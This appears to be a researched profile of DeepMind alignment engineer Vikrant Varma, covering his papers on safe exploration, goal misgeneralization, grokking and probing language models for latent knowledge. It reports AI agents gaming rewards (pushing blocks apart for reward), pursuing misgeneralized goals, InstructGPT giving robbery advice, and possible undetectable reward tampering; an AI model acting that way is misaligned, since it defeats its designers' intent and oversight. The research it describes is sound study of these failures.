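# Vikrant Varma: career and work as an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind

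## Who is Vikrant Varma, and how did he come to work on AI alignment?

Vikrant Varma is a research engineer known for his work on AI alignment at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research laboratory. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Designers usually train a system by rewarding outputs that look good to them, but they have little insight into how the system produces them, so a system that behaves well in training may not behave well in a new situation. Varma has co-written papers on neural networks that learn the wrong goal and on "grokking", a network's abrupt shift from memorizing its training data to handling unseen data. He has also co-written papers on ways to read a model's knowledge from its internal computations and on MONA, a training method meant to curb reward hacking (earning high reward in a way the designers did not want).

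A research engineer builds and runs experiments and often helps shape the research. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, a recruitment notice whose contents date it to about May 2022, placed the job between research scientist, which required a stronger record of papers, and software engineer, which required more skill with large-scale software. The boundaries were blurry, and research engineers could propose and lead projects. They did not need a PhD. As a rough test, the recruiters were probably interested in anyone who shared their aims and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours.

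Varma joined the Alignment Team, which studied how to keep AI systems from knowingly acting against their designers' wishes. The team ran many small projects at once.

### From software engineering to alignment

Nearly everything public about Varma's path comes from an April 2024 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on catastrophic risks from AI, with its host, Daniel Filan. Varma said that he had mostly worked in software engineering, joined DeepMind around 2019, and was working on the alignment team about a year later. He had no research experience at that time. He wanted to find out how engineering could improve alignment projects, and for the next two or three years he was mainly learning. He tried to understand how people thought about alignment and what his colleagues wanted to work on, then asked which of their projects would gain most from "good engineering fast".

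Neither Varma's author page on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, nor the computer science bibliography dblp lists his education or his employers before DeepMind.

Filan asked Varma whether a common idea lay behind his papers on goal misgeneralization (a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal), grokking and hidden knowledge in language models. Varma first answered that an engineer without much research experience could take these projects on. According to *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, members of the Alignment Team could start a project once they had found enough collaborators and persuaded their manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as the alternatives. Many of the projects used small models that were less challenging to engineer, so an engineer's advantage there was probably more in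 working quickly than in handling huge systems.

The same notice listed work in progress, including demonstrations of systems that learn the wrong goal and an attempt to explain grokking. Varma's papers on those subjects came out in October 2022 and September 2023. He had been on the team for about two years when the notice appeared, so it may well describe projects he was already working on.

By 2024 his criteria had changed. He told Filan that he now felt drawn to high-risk, high-reward work that might matter if the default plan for alignment failed, and that other people might be neglecting. He described his role as a mix of proposing research ideas, learning from more experienced people in the field, and doing engineering.

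His project at the time fitted both the old criterion and the new one. He was working on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. He was very new to this research. He was drawn to it partly because, as Varma recalled, the leading interpretability researcher Chris Olah had said that if sparse autoencoders worked out, the remaining problem would be mostly engineering. Filan objected that a lot of science was left to do. Varma agreed, but still thought sparse autoencoders offered a more direct path to studying the largest models than earlier techniques had.

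### Two early papers

Varma's first listed paper, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020), came out in December 2020, around the time he moved into alignment. Its 29 named contributors trained simulated robots to follow spoken-style instructions in the Playroom, a set of virtual rooms with random furniture and toys. They first recorded people playing in pairs. One player, the setter, received a prompt such as "ask the other player to lift something" and typed an instruction of their own. The other, the solver, carried it out. The recordings came to 610,608 episodes, or about two years of interaction.

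Human raters judged that an agent that only copied the recorded actions succeeded as a solver in 20% of episodes. Interactive training and extra learning objectives raised this to 57%, or 59% when the agent interacted with people live. Pairs of humans succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Varma worked on the evaluation models and on running and analyzing experiments. Nobody can easily write a program that checks whether a robot has done what a person casually asked for, so the team trained a network on human judgments. The network took a video of the episode and the instruction, and estimated the probability that the solver had succeeded.

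The training data contained only human play, 93% of it successful, so a network that always answered "success" would score misleadingly well. Abramson and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures identified correctly, so that random guessing scores 50%. The evaluation model scored 82% on human episodes but only 62% on the best agent's, while additional human raters scored about 90%. The model was therefore unreliable on single attempts, but its errors mostly averaged out. Across many versions of the agent, its predicted success rates closely followed the human ratings, with an R² of 0.92, which made it useful for ranking agents.

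The Playroom team suggested that such a model, if it became robust enough, could also serve as the reward in training. Learned rewards are central to Varma's second paper, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which is about safe exploration. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, so it ordinarily has to do something dangerous, such as driving off a cliff, before it can learn not to. The paper tests ReQueST, a method that lets the agent encounter dangers in imagination instead. Siddharth Reddy and others introduced ReQueST in 2020, but they had tried it only in simple two-dimensional settings, with a program in place of the human judge.

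The work began with twenty contractors, who each spent eight hours steering through a three-dimensional world under instructions to explore it thoroughly and avoid danger. They produced 15,000 trajectories, or about ten million frames. The team used these to train a dynamics model, in effect a learned simulator, which is a network that predicts the next frames from past frames and a sequence of actions. The training penalized errors many steps ahead, which kept long generated sequences coherent enough for a person to judge.

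Next the team fed random actions into the simulator to generate 500 imagined trajectories. A contractor watched clips from them and used a mouse to draw a "reward sketch" for each, a curve showing the reward at every moment on a scale from −1 to 1. The goal was to collect apples, so the curve rose as the agent approached the nearest visible apple, fell as it moved away, and went below zero near danger. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the curve's height from a single frame.

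A reward model trained on random clips has blind spots, and an agent that seeks reward will tend to find them, so the team looked for them first. They worked backwards from the predicted reward through both networks to calculate how each action affected that reward, then adjusted the actions to make the imagined trajectory score as high or as low as possible. They made 100 trajectories of each kind. If the model had given a high score to something useless, the contractor's new sketch exposed the mistake, and the team retrained the model on the corrected data. The two rounds of sketching took ten hours of human work, compared with 160 hours for the exploration.

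The agent entered the actual environment only after this. (That environment was itself a game-like simulation, though the method treats it as the real world.) To plan, the agent generated 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each and added up the predicted rewards for each sequence, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by 0.99^*t* so that later rewards counted less. It carried out the first 50 actions of the sequence with the highest total and then planned again.

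Each arena held two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge. Rahtz and colleagues compared ReQueST there with R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning agent that received the true reward for each apple. R2D2 learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. The ReQueST agent ate two on average, and its training involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, which the abstract rounds to "an order of magnitude". All of those falls were accidents by contractors during the exploration. The team also discarded all trajectories that contained a fall and repeated the whole procedure, including new sketches, and the final agent was about as safe as before.

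The other version of the task is closer to Varma's later interests. In this version, the distance between two red blocks in the arena determined a conventional agent's reward, so the agent could raise its reward by pushing them apart. R2D2 did this, which kept its reward high whatever else it did, and it barely learned to collect apples. The ReQueST agent, which took its reward from the learned model instead, was the only one that could do the task, although it touched the blocks fairly often in the smallest arenas.

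The result has limits beyond the missing third apple. Human sketches supplied only part of the reward. They rewarded closeness to an apple, so the best strategy would have been to walk up to one and stand there. To prevent this, the team programmed a bonus of 100 for the moment when a high predicted reward suddenly collapsed, a sign that the agent had eaten the apple. The quality of the feedback also mattered a great deal. When the team used simple labels ("good", "unsafe", "neutral") instead of sketches, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about ten of the 500 random trajectories showed an apple being eaten.

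Rahtz and colleagues raised the most serious worry for alignment. Their method assumes that people can recognize an unsafe state, but a future system might tamper with its reward in ways that people cannot recognize. They left testing on a physical robot for later work.

### The team and his place in it

DeepMind has had a team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, since 2016. By about May 2022, DeepMind had split the work between two groups. In rough terms, according to *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, the Alignment Team generated approaches and the Scalable Alignment Team made them work on the strongest models available. The Scalable Alignment Team ran fewer and larger projects, mostly with language models, and its central idea was to have AI systems criticize their own answers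 so that human supervisors could judge them better.

Varma's interview with Filan took place during a reorganization. He described a team split roughly evenly between tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability, help for the people who rate AI outputs, and newer projects such as debate between AI systems. Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley, had recently joined, and DeepMind was starting an alignment team in the San Francisco Bay Area. Varma called this an inflection point for safety at the company and said the team was the best place he had worked, though he was speaking publicly about his own employer.

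By early 2025 the two groups had become the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), DeepMind's main group for technical work on severe harms from AI. One half of its work, AGI Alignment, includes interpretability and better human oversight. The other, Frontier Safety, develops and applies the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. Rohin Shah, Varma's most frequent co-author, leads the team. In early 2025 he shared its leadership with Dragan, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, and Shane Legg was executive sponsor. Members still mostly chose their own projects, if they could convince Shah that the work had a decent chance of helping. Engineers remain in demand. According to Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed him, Shah thinks that building safety features into Google's Gemini models calls for more software engineering relative to machine-learning research.

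dblp's *Vikrant Varma* page lists ten distinct preprints, and these are the people who appear on at least three of them with him:

| Co-author | Joint preprints (of ten) | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | 7 | 2022–2025 |
| Zachary Kenton | 6 | 2020–2025 |
| János Kramár | 4 | 2023–2024 |
| Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy, Senthooran Rajamanoharan | 4 each | 2024–2025 |
| Sebastian Farquhar | 3 | 2023–2025 |
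| Ramana Kumar | 3 | 2022–2023 |
| Tom Lieberum | 3 | 2024 |

Kenton has worked with Varma from the start. They had the same two tasks on the Playroom paper, and Kenton co-authored every preprint of Varma's up to the end of 2023. Nanda, Conmy, Rajamanoharan and Lieberum first appear as co-authors on the sparse autoencoder papers of 2024. A long author list is weak evidence that any two people on it worked closely together, and one of Varma's preprints with Shah, Kenton, Farquhar, Nanda, Conmy and Rajamanoharan has thirty authors.

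In April 2024, Filan introduced Varma as a research engineer at Google DeepMind and technical lead of its sparse autoencoder effort. This is the latest dated statement of his job; his forum profile also calls him a research engineer at DeepMind, but that line is undated. He was probably still there a year later, since he is listed on the thirty-author preprint *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) with all four of ASAT's leaders and Legg, though dblp shows no affiliations. As of February 2026, dblp listed nothing of his newer than the conference version of the MONA paper, from ICML 2025. His current employer and role can't be determined from these pages.

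## What has he helped find out about how trained networks generalize?

Many different internal solutions can fit the same training data, and they may behave differently only on new inputs. Varma's paper on goal misgeneralization collects cases in which training produced the wrong solution. His paper on grokking explains why, in small networks, a solution that generalizes can replace one that only memorizes.

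### Goal misgeneralization

Varma and Rohin Shah contributed equally to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which lists Shah first and Varma second. The paper describes a failure in which a system learns an unintended goal that leads to good performance in training. In a new situation, the system still pursues that goal competently, but doing so leads to bad performance.

Two more familiar failures fall outside this definition. The first is specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the system exploits the mistake, as R2D2 did when it pushed the red blocks apart in Varma's earlier experiment. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the feedback during training is correct. The second is incompetence, as when a robot loses its skill in an unfamiliar room and falls over. A system with a misgeneralized goal keeps its skill but uses it for the wrong end. *How undesired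 goals can arise with correct rewards*, a 2022 DeepMind post that Varma wrote with Shah, Krakovna and others, describes this as capabilities that generalize while the goal does not.

The clearest example is an agent that had to visit locations in a particular order. It received a reward for going to the correct next location and a penalty for going to a wrong one. In training it had a partner, an expert bot that always followed the correct order and dropped out at a random point in the episode. The agent learned to do about as well as the expert. But while the partner was present, visiting the locations in the right order and following the partner involved the same moves, because the partner was never wrong.

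The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the locations in the worst possible order. Videos show the agent following its new partner from one penalty to the next, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It still had its skills, since it could find its way around and keep up with its partner. It also received its rewards as an input, so in principle it had the information to notice that something was wrong.

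The paper's other examples come from quite different systems:

- An agent in a simple grid world learned to collect apples, and shields against monsters. It went on collecting shields when there were no monsters left.
- Another agent learned to chop trees as fast as it could and wiped them out, when the best policy was to let them regrow.
- Gopher, a DeepMind language model, saw a few worked examples in which it asked for the values of unknown variables before doing a sum. It then asked redundant questions when nothing was unknown.
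- InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store.

The InstructGPT case is hard to classify. The raters who scored its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded the robbery advice, which would make it specification gaming. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, the team reported asking InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that raters would have disagreed. The team proposed asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the goal had misgeneralized. They expected such questions to get harder to settle as systems grew more complex.

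One commenter there objected that the examples were failures of capability, since the designers had changed the environment and given the agent no means to adapt. This objection seems hasty for the agent with the bad partner, whose skills plainly survived the change, but it is stronger for language models. One of the team conceded that they had trouble attributing any simple goal to such models in strange circumstances. This person also agreed that competent misgeneralization was not the default in current systems, but did not expect that to last as systems became more capable. The team had not needed to coax this behavior out of the agent with the bad partner or InstructGPT.

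One remedy is more varied training data. A few episodes with an incompetent partner would have separated the two goals, but designers have to think of the relevant variation in advance. Another is for the system to track several goals that fit the training data and act only where they agree, or else ask a person. Too many goals may fit, though, which would make the system overcautious. Continual learning does not remove the problem, because each new action tests what the system has learned so far. The tree-chopping agent was learning continually, but it recovered only because the trees eventually grew back, and a slight change to the environment would have made the loss permanent.

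*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) has since improved on the first remedy. In its method, an adversary chooses the training levels that maximize the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best available reward and the reward the agent earned. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on levels where that goal and the intended one call for different behavior, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels. In one environment, training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal when only 1% of them distinguished the two goals, while every regret-based method avoided it. In another environment, Keys and Chests, one way of estimating regret failed to identify the useful levels. The method also needs at least a few distinguishing levels to work with, so developers need less foresight than before, but still some.

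Other researchers have adopted the concept. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites Shah, Varma and their co-authors and divides the ways training for reward can go wrong into goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization. It illustrates goal misgeneralization with an agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. Because the coin was usually at the end of the level, the agent learned to go to the end of the level instead of seeking the coin.

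### Why study the science of deep learning?

The agent with the bad partner shows that training can find the wrong solution, but not which solution training will find in general. Varma told Filan that answering the more general question was the main reason to study what he called the science of deep learning. If researchers knew what kinds of programs a training process tends to produce, they could say more about how a network will behave in a new situation. He contrasted this with mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the parts of a single network work. He said many of his opinions on this subject came from talking to Shah, who had been pushing for such work.

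Varma thought the field was tractable and neglected. Researchers can study its many confusing phenomena as natural scientists would, by proposing a theory, deriving predictions and testing them. He thought companies had little incentive to do this work because it is risky and may not improve a large model for a long time. Filan replied that a company interested in profit ought to value a deep insight as much as a safety researcher does. Varma admitted he was guessing about the funding, and added that far fewer people could do this work well than could improve a model's training performance.

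Varma saw grokking as a good place to start. Alethea Power and others at OpenAI reported in 2021 that a small network had memorized its training data and then, after about ten times as much further training, suddenly generalized. This superficially resembles a worrying scenario in which an AI system behaves normally and then abruptly changes, but Varma was more interested in why the network changed at all when its training performance was already nearly perfect. Filan said he knew of no grokking in training runs that people cared about, so the case for studying it depends on whether the explanation also applies to larger networks.

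### A theory of grokking

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed that two solutions compete inside the network. Varma is listed first, but he and Shah contributed equally. The paper's main example is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113², or 12,769, possible sums. The team trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on some of these sums and tested it on the rest.

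The network can memorize each training sum separately. It can also learn a general method, which Neel Nanda and others had worked out by examining trained networks. The method treats numbers as rotations around a circle and gives each candidate answer c a score, or logit:

o(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The sum runs over a few whole numbers k, which differ from network to network. For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1, its maximum. For a wrong answer, at least some of the cosines are almost certainly lower.

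Varma and colleagues called the part of the network's computation that carries out each solution a circuit. Which circuit wins depends on the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = average of −log[exp(o(right answer)) / Σ exp(o(c))] + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the network gives the right answer a much higher logit than the other answers. The second term, weight decay, penalizes large parameters. Here θ is all the network's parameters, ‖θ‖ is their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), and α sets the strength of the penalty.

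Once a network gets every training example right, it can always lower the first term of its loss further by scaling up its logits, which makes its answers more confident. This normally takes larger parameters, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, the network keeps changing after it reaches perfect training accuracy because it can still reduce its loss by shifting parameter norm from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one.

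Explaining the delay also requires assuming that the network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly than it memorizes. Varma explained this slower learning to Filan with an idea from Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. A general method has several components that are useful only together, so each grows slowly until the others are in place, whereas memorization can proceed one example at a time.

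To check that these ingredients were enough, the team built a simulation with two lookup tables in place of the circuits. Both tables gave correct answers on the training data, but the memorizing table was confidently wrong on the test data. Training adjusted a weight w on each table. The penalty for a table was (w^(1/κ) × P)², where P is the parameter norm it needs at a weight of one, and κ describes how quickly logits grow as parameters grow. (Multiplying all the parameters by 2 multiplies the logits by 2^κ.)

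The simulation reproduced grokking. When the team made the generalizing table less efficient, it never took over. When they let both tables learn equally fast, test performance improved at once.

They also proved that the best weights depend on κ. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets all the weight. If κ is below 2, the weight is divided among the circuits in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is a circuit's norm. The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3. It gave the memorizing table twice the norm of the generalizing one, so the generalizing table should end up with eight times the weight.

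### The critical dataset size

The team's explanation for why the generalizing circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A circuit that adds modulo 113 already handles any new sum, so it needs no extra parameter norm when the dataset grows. A memorizing circuit has to change for almost every new example, and these changes can't make it more efficient, because training would already have favored the changed version if they did. With only a handful of examples, memorizing is presumably more efficient. So there should be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

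This led to two predictions of behavior that, as far as the team knew, nobody had reported. The first is ungrokking. If a network that has already generalized is trained further on a subset smaller than the critical size, memorizing becomes more efficient, and the network should return to it. The strength of weight decay should not affect the subset size at which this happens, because it multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally and leaves their relative efficiency unchanged. It may, however, change how long the switch takes.

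The second is semi-grokking. Near the critical size the two circuits are about equally efficient, and if κ is below 2 the network should settle on a mixture of both. Its test accuracy would then rise late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but only to a middling level. If κ is 2 or more, the network ends up with only one of the circuits, so semi-grokking was possible under the theory but not guaranteed.

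### The experiments

The team first measured efficiency directly. They trained some networks on random labels, which leave no rule to find, so these networks could only memorize. They trained others on large datasets and kept the networks that had generalized, meaning those in which more than 95% of the output's norm came from the cosine pattern. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random seed, which fixes a network's starting parameters. The memorizing networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce a given logit as the dataset grew, while the generalizing networks needed the same norm at every size.

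To test for ungrokking, Varma and his colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training them on subsets of various sizes. Test accuracy stayed high for subsets above a certain size and dropped sharply to nearly zero below it. As predicted, the accuracy curves were nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay. Networks also showed ungrokking on nine other tasks, including other modular arithmetic, and in most of them weight decay did not affect the size at which accuracy dropped.

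Semi-grokking was much harder to produce. The time a network takes to grok rises extremely fast as the dataset shrinks, and chance differences between runs shift the critical size. The team therefore trained 200 networks, ten seeds at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, hoping that some would land close enough to the critical size. At least six ended in clear semi-grokking, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others paused at middling test accuracy before generalizing fully. One network with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million passes through the data, stayed there for another 10 million, and then jumped to 100%. The team suspected that this network had found a more efficient generalizing circuit, and guessed that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalized fully with more time.

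Reviewers repeatedly asked whether ungrokking was just catastrophic forgetting, in which networks lose old skills, usually when they train on new data. Varma and colleagues accept that it is a special case, but they can say much more about it. Ungrokking requires no new examples, only the removal of old ones. The loss is also sudden, and its extent does not depend on the strength of weight decay.

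Varma told Filan that the use of a subset also counted against rival explanations of grokking. If a network groks because it finds the right internal representation of the problem, it already has that representation when ungrokking begins, so something else must explain why it loses it. The idea that the network finds the right circuit by a random walk has the same problem. The ungrokking prediction is the strongest part of the paper because it was specific and surprising, and the other explanations did not obviously lead to it.

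### Where the theory falls short

Filan asked what a "circuit" corresponds to inside a real network. In the theory, the two circuits have separate parameters and interact only when their logits are added. Varma called this "completely unrealistic". Much of the parameter norm is in the same weights before and after a network generalizes, far more than expected by chance. He thought both circuits probably build on weights that happened to be large at the start, but he did not understand well how the circuits interact.

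The theory also does not explain why the random seed matters so much. Filan had expected training to find the most efficient circuit for such a simple task. Varma replied that the general method is a family of methods, because networks use different values of k, and that training evidently does not always find the best one. He was not sure why some are more efficient than others.

The theory also does not give a number for the critical size. Varma first told Filan that the team could predict it exactly. When Filan questioned this, Varma agreed that they could predict only a sharp change at a point unaffected by weight decay. That point also varies. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalized fell to the same level only at 800 to 1,000. The paper's appendix accordingly calls the critical size "an oversimplified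 concept".

Varma and colleagues considered the biggest limitation of their explanation to be that grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly. They concluded that the explanation was incomplete but not wrong, and suggested that something in ordinary training also favors efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. Filan suggested testing this directly by finding a case of grokking without weight decay and looking for ungrokking there. Varma agreed that the theory predicts ungrokking in that case, but cautioned that dataset size might not be the right thing to vary. He also made a new prediction that, if κ is small enough, some memorization should survive even with plenty of data, leaving a small gap between training and test performance. He said that such a gap does exist and that its size should be predictable from measurements of the two circuits' efficiency.

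### Later work on grokking

The modulo-113 task has become a common test case. *ExPLAIND* (2025) presents a method for tracing a model's behavior to its components, data and training steps. Its first case study uses the "well-studied" version of the task from Varma and colleagues.

Several studies from 2026 support the link between grokking and parameter norm. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, ran 356 networks to completion, of which 297 grokked. When it grokked, the typical network's norm was 42% of its value at the end of memorization. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, in a fixed setup, networks grok when their norm falls to a particular value, give or take a few percent. With strong weight decay, this value hardly moved across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to grok changed sevenfold. These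 results fit a switch to a more efficient circuit, but they are not decisive, because weight decay shrinks parameters whatever the reason for grokking.

Weight decay's role looks less simple than it did in 2023. In Kataria's runs, doubling it shortened the time to grok by about a third, which agrees with the theory. But Kataria also found that below a certain strength of weight decay, networks did not generalize however long they trained. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports something similar for a tiny network learning addition modulo 10. The share of seeds that grokked rose from 20% with no weight decay to 90% at a strength of 0.1, then fell to zero at 1.0, where the network could learn almost nothing.

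Neither result contradicts the ungrokking experiment, which took networks that had already generalized and tested where they ended up. The theory is less good at describing whether a network will generalize from a random start. Training time may also be part of the answer. Kataria's networks took from 100 to somewhat over 100,000 steps to go from memorizing to generalizing, while one of Varma's needed 18 million.

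Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) posed a more direct challenge in *When Data Falls Short*. They trained a "teacher" network on arithmetic modulo 113 until it grokked, then used its outputs to help train a "student" on arithmetic modulo 107. When trained on only 20% of the possible sums, students without a teacher failed to generalize within 30,000 iterations, while students with one generalized even without weight decay and while their parameter norm was rising. They concluded that neither weight decay nor a shrinking norm is essential to grokking.

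That conclusion is sound, but it weakens the theory less than it may seem to. Varma and colleagues had already accepted that grokking can happen without weight decay, and a teacher's outputs carry information that the training examples lack. The critical threshold is also doubtful. Twenty percent of the sums modulo 107 is about 2,290 examples, more than Varma's team used in any of their semi-grokking runs. Many of those runs generalized after millions of passes, so the students without a teacher may just have needed more training.

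*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) removes memorization altogether by using a linear network that cannot memorize its data. Test error stayed well above training error for a long time, and then both fell abruptly. This is grokking only in a loose sense, since training performance was not already near its best. Still, it shows that a late, sudden improvement does not require a memorizing circuit. Varma and colleagues had argued that their ingredients were sufficient for grokking, not necessary.

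*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorizing and generalizing. Small models generalized without delay even when they had room to memorize, much as the lookup tables did when both learned equally fast. However, once weight decay varied, the point where the measured times for memorizing and generalizing crossed was a poor predictor of the onset of grokking.

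Varma and colleagues had hoped that others would study efficiency in more realistic settings. A related idea has now appeared in work on large language models by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026). *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* examines why a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples often starts giving "evil" answers on unrelated subjects, a result that surveyed experts had failed to predict. The model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but the researchers found the general solution more stable and more efficient. This suggests that efficiency may favor a general solution even when nobody wants it, though the work does not test the grokking theory, which concerns small networks that get every training example right.

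## What has he helped find out about reading a model's knowledge from the inside?

The grokking work relied on a task so simple that researchers could work out the network's whole method. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model. Varma has also worked on the narrower problem of reading what such a model knows from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

He explained the problem to Filan with an example in the style of a report by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Suppose a model has become extremely good at predicting the next frame of a video from a camera in someone's house. It must then have some internal picture of what is happening there. If an adversary tampers with the camera so that everything looks normal, a capable enough model will detect the tampering but still predict a normal-looking frame, because that is what the camera will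 show. The prediction therefore doesn't help the owner find out whether the house is safe. Extracting the model's knowledge in such a case is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations. It can be trained on statements that people have labeled true or false, but people can only label what they know, and the most important cases are those where the model has information that people lack. A method that needed no labels therefore attracted a lot of interest.

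### Contrast-consistent search

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They reasoned that a model's beliefs should roughly obey the laws of probability, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. CCS searches the model's activations for something that behaves this way.

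The method starts with a set of yes-or-no questions. Each question becomes a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The researchers run both texts through the model and record the activations at one layer.

The most obvious difference within each pair is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researchers normalize the two groups separately. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and divide by the standard deviation, then do the same for the "No" group. They hope the main remaining difference is whether the completed statement is true.

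Next they train a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the normalized activations φ and squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p(x) = sigmoid(θ · φ(x) + b)

Training adjusts the weights θ and the constant b to minimize this loss, summed over all the pairs:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second rewards confidence, since otherwise a probe could be perfectly consistent by answering 0.5 to everything. This term adds 0.25 per pair to that probe's loss, but only 0.01 for a probe that answers 0.9 and 0.1. The answer to a question is "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the researchers choose the direction that gives better than 50% accuracy.

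### Why almost anything satisfies the loss

Varma and his colleagues were optimistic about CCS at first but changed their minds after trying to make it work, as they explain in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023). Sebastian Farquhar, Varma and Zachary Kenton contributed equally to the paper and are listed in random order.

The paper's first theorem applies to any feature h that is 0 or 1 for each question, such as whether the question contains the letter "q". A probe can output h on the "Yes" text and 1 − h on the "No" text. The two outputs always add up to one, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too. This probe therefore achieves the best possible loss, and its answer to every question is h.

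The second theorem covers realistic probes, whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1. Take any trained probe and reverse its answers on whichever questions you like, replacing p with 1 − p for both texts in the pair. The loss stays exactly the same. (This holds for a corrected loss. The original confidence term looked only for outputs near 0, so a probe forced to give one constant answer would choose 0.4 rather than treating both sides of 0.5 alike.)

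The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. They do show that the CCS objective does not, in principle, single out knowledge. If CCS does find knowledge, the reason must be that knowledge happens to be the easiest suitable feature to extract, and only experiments can show whether it is.

### Banana, shed and Alice

The team tested CCS on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and on two 11-billion-parameter versions of Google's T5, one of them tuned to follow instructions. They also tried two standard unsupervised methods on the same contrast pairs. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

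The main test used movie reviews, and the probe was meant to detect whether each review was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, all three methods did well on Chinchilla. The team then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means instead detected which word had been added. CCS results varied with the starting point, but a substantial number of its probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

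The original CCS procedure trains about ten probes and keeps the one with the lowest loss, to guard against bad starting points. Varma told Filan he thought this would have made matters worse here, because the probes with lower loss tended to be the ones that detected the distractor. Many other probes detected neither the words nor the sentiment. The team looked at examples of how these probes sorted the reviews but could not work out what they had learned.

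Filan was puzzled that a linear probe could learn this. The probe has to give a high value to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a low value to the other two combinations, to satisfy the consistency term. No weighted sum of the label and the word can do that, so the model's activations must already contain the combination. Varma thought this was less strange than it sounds, since models probably compute many joint functions of their input. Even when CCS works as intended, it relies on a similar combination, whether the label agrees with the review. Normalization removes the label but leaves its combinations with other things.

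A stray "Banana" is an artificial distraction, and Chinchilla had no instruction tuning to help it ignore the word. The instruction-tuned T5 was less affected, and on a topic-classification dataset even Chinchilla's probes mostly found the right answer. In a more natural test, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly assigned opinion of each review. On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, this time without the variation between CCS probes. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, but it took several in the instruction-tuned T5.

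In a subtler version, Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. The task was to pick the topic of a text from two choices, and worked examples showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, avoided the answer "company" even when it was right. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of Chinchilla's CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on these texts, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate, and so did the probes on the instruction-tuned T5.

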